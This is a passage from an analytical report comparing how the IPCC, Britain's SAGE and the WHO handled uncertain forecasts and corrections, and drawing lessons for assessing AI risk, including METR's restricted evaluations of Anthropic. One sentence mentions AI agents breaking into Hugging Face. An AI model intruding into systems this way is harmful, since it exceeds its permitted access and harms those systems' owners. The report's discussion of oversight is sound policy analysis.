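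The best-known example is the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending mainly on emissions. The range left out rapid changes in ice sheet flow in Greenland and Antarctica because the authors thought there was too little published research to estimate them. They disclosed this in the summary and added that they could not give an upper limit. But a coastal planner who copied the 59-centimetre figure would have taken it for the worst case, even though it left out the process most likely to cause one.

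Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012) found that sea level rose by 3.2 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2011, 60% faster than the IPCC's best estimate of 2.0. They also found that global temperature closely followed the IPCC's projections.

Hausfather and colleagues tested the temperature forecasts more thoroughly in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). They compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, four of them from IPCC reports, with later measurements. Ten were consistent with the warming that occurred. A climate model with accurate physics can still give a wrong projection if its users misjudge future carbon dioxide emissions, so the researchers also corrected for the difference between the assumed and actual influences on the climate. After that correction, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

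The IPCC's caution therefore did not make all its numbers too low. Its temperature projections did well because the models included the main processes. Its sea-level projections did worse because the IPCC left out a process it knew about but could not model, and mentioned it only in a note. Brysse and colleagues' cultural explanation may also be right, but their collection of underpredictions can't show how often scientists err in each direction. An AI panel would repeat the sea-level mistake if it projected future hacking ability from the current trend and mentioned only in a note that AI might speed up AI research.

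### Disagreement in numbers

When researchers can't model a process, they can ask the people who study it. In structured expert elicitation, each expert gives a median for an uncertain quantity and a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. The experts also answer test questions whose answers the organisers already know. Experts whose ranges contain the truth about as often as they should, without being uselessly wide, get more weight in the combined result.

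Jonathan Bamber, an ice-sheet researcher, and Willy Aspinall, a risk specialist, used this method to fill the gap left by the 2007 report. In their 2013 study, the combined judgement of 13 experts gave a 5% chance that the ice sheets would add more than 84 centimetres to sea level by 2100. De Vries and van de Wal (2015) objected that this figure hid how strongly the experts disagreed. They combined the same answers with a method that gave less influence to extreme views, and got 53 centimetres. A city building a sea wall would want both numbers and the individual answers behind them.

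Bamber, Aspinall and colleagues repeated the exercise with 22 experts in 2019.

| Ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2100 | Median | 5% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C of warming | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C of warming | 51 cm | 178 cm |

With the other causes of sea-level rise added, the total rise in the warmer case had a 5% chance of exceeding two metres. The IPCC's 2013 report had put the top of its range for high emissions at 98 centimetres, less than half as much. The two estimates disagree less than these figures suggest, because the IPCC called its range only "likely", which leaves up to a third of the probability outside it. In 2021 the IPCC kept a similar range and added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres. This was more useful to readers than the 2007 text because it gave a number for the extreme case and warned that the evidence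 for it was weak.

### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC has also overstated a danger. Its 2007 report on the impacts of climate change said the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if warming continued at the current rate. Many of them are far too thick to melt that quickly. The authors had taken the claim from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article about one glaciologist's views. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors did not properly address their comments.

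The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, at first dismissed the Indian environment ministry's criticism of the panel's statements on the glaciers. In January 2010, almost three years after publication, the IPCC admitted that the date was poorly substantiated and that it had not followed its own rules on evidence. The claim had never been in the summary that governments approved, and the wider finding that glaciers were shrinking remained valid. But opponents of climate policy could now cite a real mistake, and the slow response made it look worse.

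In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's methods. That August the council concluded that the assessment process had been successful overall but that the IPCC's response to errors had been slow and inadequate. It also found that some statements given high confidence in the 2007 report on impacts were vague or rested on little evidence. It recommended a small executive committee that could act between the large meetings, a conflict-of-interest policy, and a stronger role for review editors. Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote their guidance partly in response.

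In 2011 the IPCC adopted a procedure for handling errors. If the authors accept that they made a mistake, they normally draft the correction. If they don't, a small group that includes at least one person from outside the chapter team examines the claim, and a committee of at least three independent experts may then review it. The deadlines for these stages add up to eight months. If the two sides still disagree, the IPCC publishes a "contested erratum" so that readers learn of the dispute. Governments must consent to corrections to an approved summary, but they can delegate that decision to the executive committee.

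An AI panel needs a similar correction procedure with shorter deadlines. A time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months more than triples in eight months, so a correction made on the IPCC's timetable might arrive when the original claim no longer matters.

### What carries over to AI

| | Climate | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Well-tested physics explains why greenhouse gases warm the planet | Researchers can extend trends in test scores, but no comparable theory predicts which abilities will come next |
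| Speed of change | Decades | Months |
| Data | Mostly public, from weather stations, ships and satellites | Public benchmarks, but companies hold most data on use and on unreleased models |
| Commercial ownership | Nobody owns the atmosphere, though companies profit from what changes it | Companies own the systems that the panel has to assess |
| Reaction to forecasts | The atmosphere can't react, but governments may cut emissions | Developers, attackers and defenders may all react within weeks |

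The theory behind AI forecasts is weaker than that behind climate forecasts, so an AI panel should be less confident than the IPCC about the long range, even when a trend has been steady. It could use the IPCC's scales to show this. For example, a panel could have expressed high confidence in AISI's trend for hacking tasks, but low confidence in any estimate of how the models would do against defended networks. The ministers who wrote to business leaders in April 2026 would then have found it harder to merge the two.

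The IPCC's pace would be too slow for most questions about AI. It chose authors for its next main reports in August 2025. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes four timetables that governments were considering, under which the first report would appear in April or May 2028 and the last could come as late as July 2029. Between August 2025 and April 2028, an AI time horizon that doubled every 4.7 months would grow more than 100-fold. Some governments want all three main reports in 2028 to inform a review under the Paris Agreement, while others think this would rush and politicise the science. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but again put off the timetable.

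Much of this delay comes from the volume of research and from negotiations between governments, which an AI panel can avoid. The AI panels already publish between their main reports. But publishing faster leaves less time for the published reviews and replies that make the IPCC's chapters trustworthy.

Climate scientists can't know how much people will emit, or how forecasts will change that, so they publish several projections, each for a stated path of emissions. Hausfather and colleagues could later separate mistakes about physics from mistakes about emissions because the old studies recorded their assumptions. An AI panel could likewise forecast abilities for stated amounts of computing power and research spending. If a government then restricted chips and progress slowed, readers could tell whether the forecast had been wrong or the policy had worked. This would be harder with forecasts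 of hacking, because a forecast may prompt defenders to fix the flaws it assumes attackers will use.

A workshop of 22 specialists considered the IPCC as a model for assessing catastrophic AI risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the workshop and describes the appeal of the IPCC's division of labour, in which independent groups build their own models and one body compares them and explains the results. A government can learn from the comparison even when the models disagree about the size of a danger. If one model puts the yearly damage from AI-assisted hacking at $1 billion and another at $10 billion, but both rank the same defence first, an official knows which defence to fund first.

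The same workshop criticised the IPCC for being open to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. AI companies and their host countries have similar motives, and Jackson and colleagues leave open how to design a body that could resist them. They also note the charge that the IPCC's results have understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. The charge is too broad given the IPCC's record on temperature, but the sea-level case supports it.

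AI assessment has a deeper difficulty that better procedures can't remove, because the AI catastrophes that most worry the workshop's participants have not happened and nobody can compare a prediction with the outcome. Bamber and Aspinall could test their experts with questions about measured quantities, and temperature forecasters can check their predictions against decades of records. For AI, Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example with a trial that measures how much AI helps a novice hacker. They add that few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons well enough to give meaningful estimates.

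Expert elicitation should work better for short-term questions about AI than for ice sheets. An organiser can ask experts in January what models will score in June, then give more weight to the most accurate experts in the next round. Most experts who forecast sea level in 2100 will die before their forecasts can be checked. Weighting could improve estimates of what hackers will be able to do with AI next year, though probably not estimates of the risk of human extinction. Publishing the answers would also show how far the experts disagreed.

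An AI panel has less reason to copy line-by-line approval than any other part of the IPCC's method. Governments would be negotiating sentences about their own companies' products, and a sentence could be out of date before the delegates agreed on it. The United States approved IPCC summaries for decades before it left, which weakens the usual argument that approval is worth these drawbacks because it keeps powerful governments committed.

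## What pandemic advice shows about speed and disagreement

The IPCC takes years to agree on a report. In March 2020 British ministers had days to decide whether to close schools, shops and workplaces because of a virus that scientists had identified only that January. Like the IPCC, the body that gave them scientific advice worked by consensus, and a public inquiry has since examined how well it did.

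### How SAGE produced its advice

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has no permanent members. When an emergency begins, the government's chief scientific adviser invites experts on that kind of emergency. Patrick Vallance held the post in 2020 and chaired SAGE with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025).

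Most estimates of how fast the virus was spreading came from a sub-group called SPI-M-O, where modelling teams from several universities compared and challenged each other's results before the group reported to SAGE. Officials from government departments could observe SAGE meetings. After each one, the secretariat wrote minutes that set out a consensus view and sent them across government once the two chairs had approved them. Vallance and Whitty also briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in person.

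Whitty said the aim was to give a central view of the science, and the spread of opinion around it where necessary. But the minutes left out minority views and only occasionally stated how confident the group was. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in SPI-M-O, thought this gave ministers too few options. Jonathan Van-Tam, Whitty's deputy, replied that a prime minister who heard many opinions would ask which one to trust and end up relying on one person. Hallett mostly agreed with Van-Tam, but she wants future minutes to state the level of confidence and explain the main uncertainties. That seems right, because a minister can handle a range around a number more easily than conflicting opinions from several experts.

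People disagree about how much consensus delays advice. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, estimated a delay of two days at most. But Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London described a much longer one in a statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). On 11 February 2020, his team published an estimate of the share of infected people who would die. SPI-M-O did not report one until after 1 March, because it wanted comparable estimates from several independent groups. Both may be right if Medley meant the time it takes to agree on a text, not the wait for other teams to produce their own figures.

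SAGE did not make policy, but its guesses about policy affected its advice. John Edmunds, another modeller, told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to study lockdowns in detail because he did not know whether they were politically acceptable. Ministers had not asked about lockdowns, so the scientists did not offer the option and ministers heard little about it.

### The doubling time in March 2020

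On 16 March Johnson announced voluntary restrictions and said that, without drastic action, cases could double every five or six days. Most early published estimates of the doubling time were between five and seven days. On 20 March SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) reported that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three to five days, and by 23 March SAGE had narrowed that range to three or four days. Johnson announced a compulsory lockdown that evening.

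A difference of two or three days sounds small, but its effect on the number of cases grows quickly.

| Doubling time | Growth in 7 days | Growth in 14 days | Growth in 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 2.2 times | 5 times | 11 times |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 7 times | 18 times |
| 4 days | 3.4 times | 11 times | 38 times |
| 3 days | 5 times | 25 times | 128 times |

The error mattered so much because restrictions work slowly. SPI-M-O expected any new measure to take two to three weeks to affect intensive-care admissions. Suppose a region can cope with 100 admissions a day and a lockdown takes 14 days to affect them. If admissions double every five days, the lockdown has to start when there are about 14 a day. If they double every three days, it has to start at four a day, when the wards still look quiet and the case for a lockdown seems weak.

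Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, found that unrestrained confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days, and that distancing measures took at least nine days to show an effect, in which time cases could grow eightfold. Britain's doubling time may have been longer. In his statement to the Inquiry, Ferguson put it at 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March, which means that cases grew 10- to 14-fold in two weeks. That is still up to twice the growth that ministers would have expected from a five-day doubling time.

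The early estimates relied heavily on the outbreak in Wuhan. Britain was testing few people outside hospitals, and its data took about a week to reach the modellers. By 13 March, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear that there were several times more cases than previously estimated. The estimated growth rate was also wrong, and correcting the number of cases did not fix it. If there are four times as many cases as estimated, the epidemic stays two doublings ahead of the forecast, but if the growth rate is wrong, the forecast gets worse every day.

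Vallance later explained that the advice changed because the doubling time turned out to be three days instead of six or seven. His explanation fits the lockdown of 23 March better than the voluntary measures of 16 March, because Johnson was still using the slower figure when he announced the earlier measures.

The modellers' later statements were easier to use. In September 2020 SPI-M-O (2020) estimated that infections had recently been doubling every 10 to 20 days but said that the current doubling time could be as short as seven days. A minister who understood doubling times could ask what would happen if the shorter figure was right. But Vallance had written in his diary on 22 July 2020 that Johnson had "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times".

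### Imperial College's Report 9

Also on 16 March, Ferguson's team published its ninth report on the virus. The team assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others, but also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. It assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die and that the epidemic had at first doubled in size every five days.

The model projected that if nobody did anything, 81% of people in Great Britain would catch the virus and about 510,000 would die. Isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping people over 70 away from others would cut deaths to about 250,000, but patients would still need eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide. Only distancing by the whole population, together with other measures such as closing schools, kept demand within capacity. In the model, these restrictions were in force most of the time until a vaccine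 arrived.

The government's scientists saw Report 9's results before publication, and other modelling groups had reached similar conclusions. It became the best-known reason for abandoning the earlier plan to slow the epidemic without trying to stop it. The report's conclusion didn't depend on the exact doubling time, because 250,000 deaths would have been unacceptable whether they came in May or in June.

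Many people took the 510,000 figure as a forecast. On 25 March, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths might stay below 20,000 with the restrictions then in place, and some commentators accused him of slashing his estimate. But the two figures assumed different policies. Only the 20,000 figure was a forecast, and it proved far too low.

Nobody can check the 510,000 figure directly, because people did change their behaviour, but the assumptions behind it are easier to check. A table in the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) puts the share of infected people who died at 0.67–1.18%, so the assumed 0.9% was a good estimate.

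Hallett found that ministers often treated scenarios as forecasts, though scenarios explore what would happen under given conditions. In autumn 2020 the government used draft worst-case scenarios as part of its public case for the second lockdown. When fewer people died than the scenarios showed, newspapers and politicians blamed the modellers.

### Planning for the wrong disease

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its first report in July 2024. In the Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), Hallett reduced the report's subject to a few questions and answered no to the first, "Were we ready?" According to Serjeants' Inn (2024), a barristers' chambers, the main finding was that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic because it had planned only for flu.

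The flu plan focused on coping with an illness that would spread whatever the government did, so it gave little thought to stopping one. Britain had no system for large-scale contact tracing and no plan for a national lockdown. Yet coronaviruses were a known danger. The table in the first report includes MERS, a coronavirus that has killed 34.3% of known patients since 2012, including three people in Britain.

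*Government failed public by preparing for wrong pandemic* (Thomas, 2024) reports that the Inquiry blamed "groupthink" for failures in the preparations. Hallett found that experts had too little freedom to express different views and that too few outsiders questioned their advice. She recommended that people from outside government regularly challenge the plans.

Covid-19 also shows that challenging expert advice does not always improve decisions. On 20 September 2020 Johnson met several scientists who disagreed with his advisers' support for tighter restrictions. He did not impose a short lockdown that month or in early October, and Hallett concluded in her second report that doing so might have shortened the November lockdown or made it unnecessary. Johnson heard a wider range of opinion at the meeting but had no way to tell which side had the better evidence. Dissenting experts are more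 useful if they have to say what observation in the next two weeks would prove them wrong.

### "Following the science"

Ministers used some version of this phrase at 15 of the 30 government press conferences held between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett criticises it for suggesting that the scientists had all agreed and that they had made the decisions. Vallance told her that it "elided the advice with the policy". Scientists can estimate that hospitals will run out of beds in two weeks, but deciding whether to close schools in response also requires a judgement about how much lost education matters. Voters can hold a minister responsible for that judgement only if the minister admits to having made it.

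At first the public couldn't see which science the government was following. The Cabinet Office did not let SAGE publish its minutes until 29 May, partly because SAGE had previously released them only after an emergency ended. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, to give advice in public. Vallance now thinks the minutes should have been published from the start. Whitty agrees that publication should be the default but warns that some scientists suffered abuse after their names became public.

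The phrase also hid a gap in the advice. The government had no economic counterpart to SAGE, and the Treasury never estimated the overall cost of a lockdown or of doing without one. Its chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, said there were too many unknowns. Epidemic modellers faced many unknowns too, but they still produced estimates that people could dispute.

### What a week's delay cost

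In her second report, published in November 2025, Hallett found that all four governments of the UK had done "too little, too late". In a statement about it, *Module 2 Report*, she called February 2020 "a lost month". She accepted that the governments had no choice but to lock down on 23 March. But she argued that they had put themselves in that position, and that the voluntary restrictions of 16 March might have shortened a lockdown or made it unnecessary if they had come sooner.

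Her best-known figure is that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. It comes from a model by Knock and colleagues, including Ferguson. The model dates from 2021, according to BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, so nobody could have used it to decide when to lock down.

The Office for Statistics Regulation, which regulates Britain's official statistics, objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the Inquiry's executive summary was too certain in stating that modelling had "established" the reduction. The regulator had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model brought both the lockdown and the voluntary measures forward by a week, while the summary mentioned only the lockdown. The figure therefore doesn't measure what a lockdown on 16 March would have achieved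 by itself.

The Inquiry's secretary, Connah (2026), admitted in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that "established" was too definitive and promised stronger checks on future summaries. He defended the wider finding because it rested on all the evidence, not on one model. The main report had said only that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect, so someone made the claim more certain when shortening the text. The modelling paper's central estimate was that deaths would have fallen from 48,600 to 25,600, but the 95% interval for the second number was wide, from 15,900 to 38,400, or between about 10,000 and 33,000 fewer deaths.

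Carl Heneghan, who was at Johnson's September meeting, and Tom Jefferson went further, arguing that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as historical fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). This is fair criticism of the summary, but it doesn't show that waiting was harmless. When infections double every four days, a week's delay lets them more than triple. According to an article in UnHerd (2025), Hallett ignored cost-benefit studies that found lockdowns did much more harm than good. Such studies matter for deciding whether to lock down at all, because the estimate of 23,000 deaths avoided can't settle that question alone. A scientist who testified wrote in allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided* that he had heard surprisingly little at the Inquiry about how to control the virus without lockdowns.

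Evans, in *SAGE advice and political decision-making*, explains the delay differently. He argues that the data people wanted before acting early could not have existed in time, so the system needed to give more weight to expert judgement. If he is right, deciding in advance how much evidence was enough would have helped more than better data. The cost-loss rule is one way to make that decision.

### Whether the virus was airborne

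On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media: "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly in droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, which soon fall to the ground. If that was right, people could protect themselves by washing their hands and keeping their distance. If the virus also floated in tiny particles, standing a metre or two apart in a closed room would not be enough, and people would need fresh air and better masks.

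There was already some evidence against the WHO's claim. After a choir rehearsal in Washington state on 10 March, 53 of the 61 people who attended fell ill, which is difficult to explain by droplets alone. In early April, a group of scientists led by Lidia Morawska, who studies airborne particles, warned the WHO directly. In July, 239 scientists supported a public appeal, and within days the WHO conceded that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. In April 2021 it told the public that people could catch the virus by inhaling infectious particles, but it did not call this "airborne" until that December, almost 21 months after its original statement.

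Part of the dispute was about the word "airborne", which many infection-control specialists used only for diseases such as measles that spread over long distances, while physicists used it for anything that floats. The WHO's advisers on the subject, mostly specialists in hospital infection, treated droplets as the default. They asked for strong proof of airborne spread, although nobody had much direct proof that large droplets were the main route. Accepting airborne spread would also have been expensive, because hospitals protect staff from airborne diseases with special masks, which were scarce. The WHO's chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said in 2022 that the organization should have changed its position much earlier.

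The WHO's worst mistake was to state as "fact" that Covid was not airborne when it only lacked proof that it was. It could have said that it didn't know and recommended opening windows in the meantime, which costs almost nothing. Japan was warning people about closed spaces, crowded places and close contact by March 2020. The British government's slogan in September 2020 was "Hands, Face, Space", and it added "Fresh Air" only in March 2021.

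### A trial that settled an argument

Doctors also disagreed about whether to give Covid-19 patients steroids, which suppress the immune system. The drugs might protect inflamed lungs or let the virus multiply. The WHO advised against using steroids routinely outside clinical trials.

RECOVERY, a trial led from Oxford by Peter Horby and Martin Landray, enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020. It randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several drugs. The researchers kept the trial simple enough for overworked hospitals. Staff filled in a short online form, and the main outcome was whether the patient was alive 28 days later. About 175 hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS) took part.

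On 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined, the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. The trial had compared 2,104 patients who received it with 4,321 who did not.

| Patient's condition on joining | Died within 28 days, with dexamethasone | Died within 28 days, usual care |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Receiving oxygen but not on a ventilator | 23.3% | 26.2% |
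| Receiving neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |

Dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight patients on ventilators who received it. Patients who needed no oxygen did slightly worse with it, although this could have been due to chance. "Dexamethasone works against Covid-19" would therefore have been a dangerous summary. The NHS made the drug standard treatment that day, but only for patients on oxygen or a ventilator.

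The same trial also ended a dispute over the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. The US Food and Drug Administration had allowed its emergency use in late March 2020 on little evidence. RECOVERY reported in early June that the drug did not help hospital patients, and the agency withdrew its permission ten days later.

SAGE's modellers could not use a randomised trial to decide about lockdowns, because nobody could assign half of Britain to one at random. Even the dexamethasone result came after the peak of the first wave, because a trial has to wait until enough patients have recovered or died. That trial was still fast, because Britain had one health service and the researchers asked a single clear question. Many hospitals elsewhere ran their own small trials, which were never likely to produce conclusive results.

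### Guidelines that change as evidence arrives

Medical guidelines often go years without revision. In a living guideline, researchers keep searching for new studies, and a panel revises a single recommendation when the evidence on it changes, without reopening the rest. In April 2020 Australian medical organisations began updating their Covid-19 treatment guidelines every week.

The WHO was slow on airborne spread but did much better with drugs. In September 2020 it published a living guideline that strongly recommended steroids for severely ill patients and advised against them for mild cases. It rated the evidence behind each recommendation. Four panel members had voted for a more cautious version of the strong recommendation, and the guideline gave their reasons, so doctors could see both what to do and why some experts hesitated.

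The panel also withdrew advice. In September 2021 it recommended a pair of antibodies, casirivimab and imdevimab, for certain patients. A year later it strongly advised against them because laboratory tests suggested they no longer worked against the Omicron variant. The first recommendation was reasonable for the virus circulating in 2021. Because readers expected new versions of the guideline, the WHO could reverse the recommendation without the embarrassment that followed its social media post.

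Living guidelines take a lot of work, since someone has to read every new study, and doctors may not notice the latest change. They also work best when good trials keep arriving. The WHO could not have used one to settle whether the virus was airborne while its advisers still disagreed about what counted as evidence.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

AISI revised its estimated doubling time for hacking tasks from 8 months to 4.7, almost the same proportional change as correcting the epidemic's doubling time from five days to three. In both cases, the shorter doubling time produces 25-fold growth in the period when the longer one produces 7-fold growth. That period is two weeks for the epidemic and about 22 months for the AI trend, so officials have more time to notice an error in the AI estimate. But twice as many infections means roughly twice as many patients, whereas a model that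 can complete tasks twice as long does not necessarily do twice as much damage.

People who misjudged Covid-19 could also see their mistake within weeks, which may not be true of AI. Anyone who underestimated the virus in early March could see the hospitals filling by the end of the month. A dangerous ability in an AI model may have no visible effect until someone uses it, so a government that waits for similar evidence may get none until a disaster happens.

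Randomized trials are better suited to testing claims about AI's usefulness than claims about its dangers. A benefits agency could randomly assign cases to caseworkers with and without an AI product, and measure wrong decisions as simply as RECOVERY measured deaths. However, dexamethasone was a drug from the 1950s that did not change during the trial, while a company may replace its model several times in 89 days. RECOVERY added new drugs and dropped old ones without starting again, and an agency could partly solve this problem by doing the same with new versions of a model. No government could use random assignment to test whether a model helps terrorists make a weapon, though it could run safe trials of some of the steps.

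The dispute over airborne transmission may be the closest parallel to disputes about AI, because AI experts also come from fields that use the same words differently. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the UN panel and its critics argued over whether to call the incident a failure of alignment or of corporate oversight. The two descriptions lead to different remedies, just as "droplet" led to advice to wash hands and "airborne" to advice to open windows. A panel dominated by one field may not notice that its choice of term also determines the remedy.

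## Whether an assessor can be independent and still see enough

SAGE's modellers waited about a week for hospital data in March 2020, but no hospital had a commercial reason to withhold it. People who assess AI depend on less willing sources, because the company that built a frontier model holds the best evidence about it, namely test scores for unreleased versions and records of how staff use them. Companies usually set conditions for sharing this evidence. An assessor who refuses the conditions stays independent but sees little, while one who accepts them sees far more but may be unable to publish it and needs the company's goodwill to get access again.

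### Four arrangements compared

| | What the assessor sees | What it may publish | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public panel using published work | Research papers and whatever companies choose to disclose | Everything | Anyone who reads the same papers |
| State tester with voluntary access | Models, often before release and sometimes without safeguards | Selected results and methods | Other testers, once the model is public |
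| Outside evaluator under an agreement | Whatever the agreement allows, up to internal data and interviews with staff | Its conclusions, and the evidence that the company does not remove | Readers, but only for the evidence that remains |
| Secret government assessment | Unreleased models and unpublished findings | Often only a conclusion or a warning | Officials with security clearance |

The panels' work is the easiest to check, but they see the least. State testers can examine the model itself, but only if the company agrees. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI in September 2026, and that the refusal raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models. On 3 December Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office, told MPs that AISI "continues to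 test the world's most capable models" before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both accounts can be true, because Elmore did not claim that AISI tests all of those models. But officials who read AISI's results also need to know which models it has not tested.

The terms for outside evaluators vary even when the evaluator and the company stay the same. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, states its terms at the top of each assessment, including its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

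| METR's subject | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one interview, and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final text |
| Anthropic's account of the risk that its models misbehave, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto the review or remove any part; removed nothing |
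| The pace of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of access to internal data, and about 15 interviews | Could remove anything that was not public; METR could disclose that it had |

A veto makes a favourable review less informative, because readers can't tell how many unfavourable ones the company would have stopped. The terms of the November assessment were better in this respect, because Anthropic could hide evidence but couldn't hide that it had done so.

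Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to leave out some sensitive findings.

### METR's estimate of the pace of research at Anthropic

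From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the data, which included the computing power used for each kind of training, benchmark scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

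METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analyses the data in other ways, and the estimate is 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'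 models are.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before if it had no help from AI.

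All this concerns tasks with clear answers. It does not show that models are improving twice as fast at choosing which experiments are worth running, and a government worried about AI designing its own successors would also need to know how quickly that skill is improving.

### What only an insider could find out

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the company was less sure. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one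 leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that Anthropic would have informed readers better by calling the result roughly two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence was not false, since it matched the company's best estimate, but it left out the doubt. An official who had set a trigger at a factor of two would have read it as a clear "no", although the private version amounted to "perhaps".

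No panel could have discovered this from published work, and a state tester with access only to the model would have missed it too. METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, when its review of the company's February risk report found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026). So close contact with the company has not visibly made METR uncritical.

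### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The report also lists the kinds of important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

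The gaps affect some of the most important conclusions. For example, METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He infers that METR has a stronger case than the public one. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Another expert who saw everything might therefore reach a different conclusion.

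Anthropic's reason has some merit. If the company has found ways to speed up AI research, publishing them would help its rivals do the same, which is the danger that METR was investigating. Secrecy also protects the company's commercial lead, so an outsider can't tell which motive led to a particular cut.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and she accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. His argument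 is the stronger one, provided that his committee can keep the report confidential. Its members would also need technical help, which AISI could provide by reading the full version and telling them whether the evidence supports the estimate.

### What a government can infer from a finding it cannot inspect

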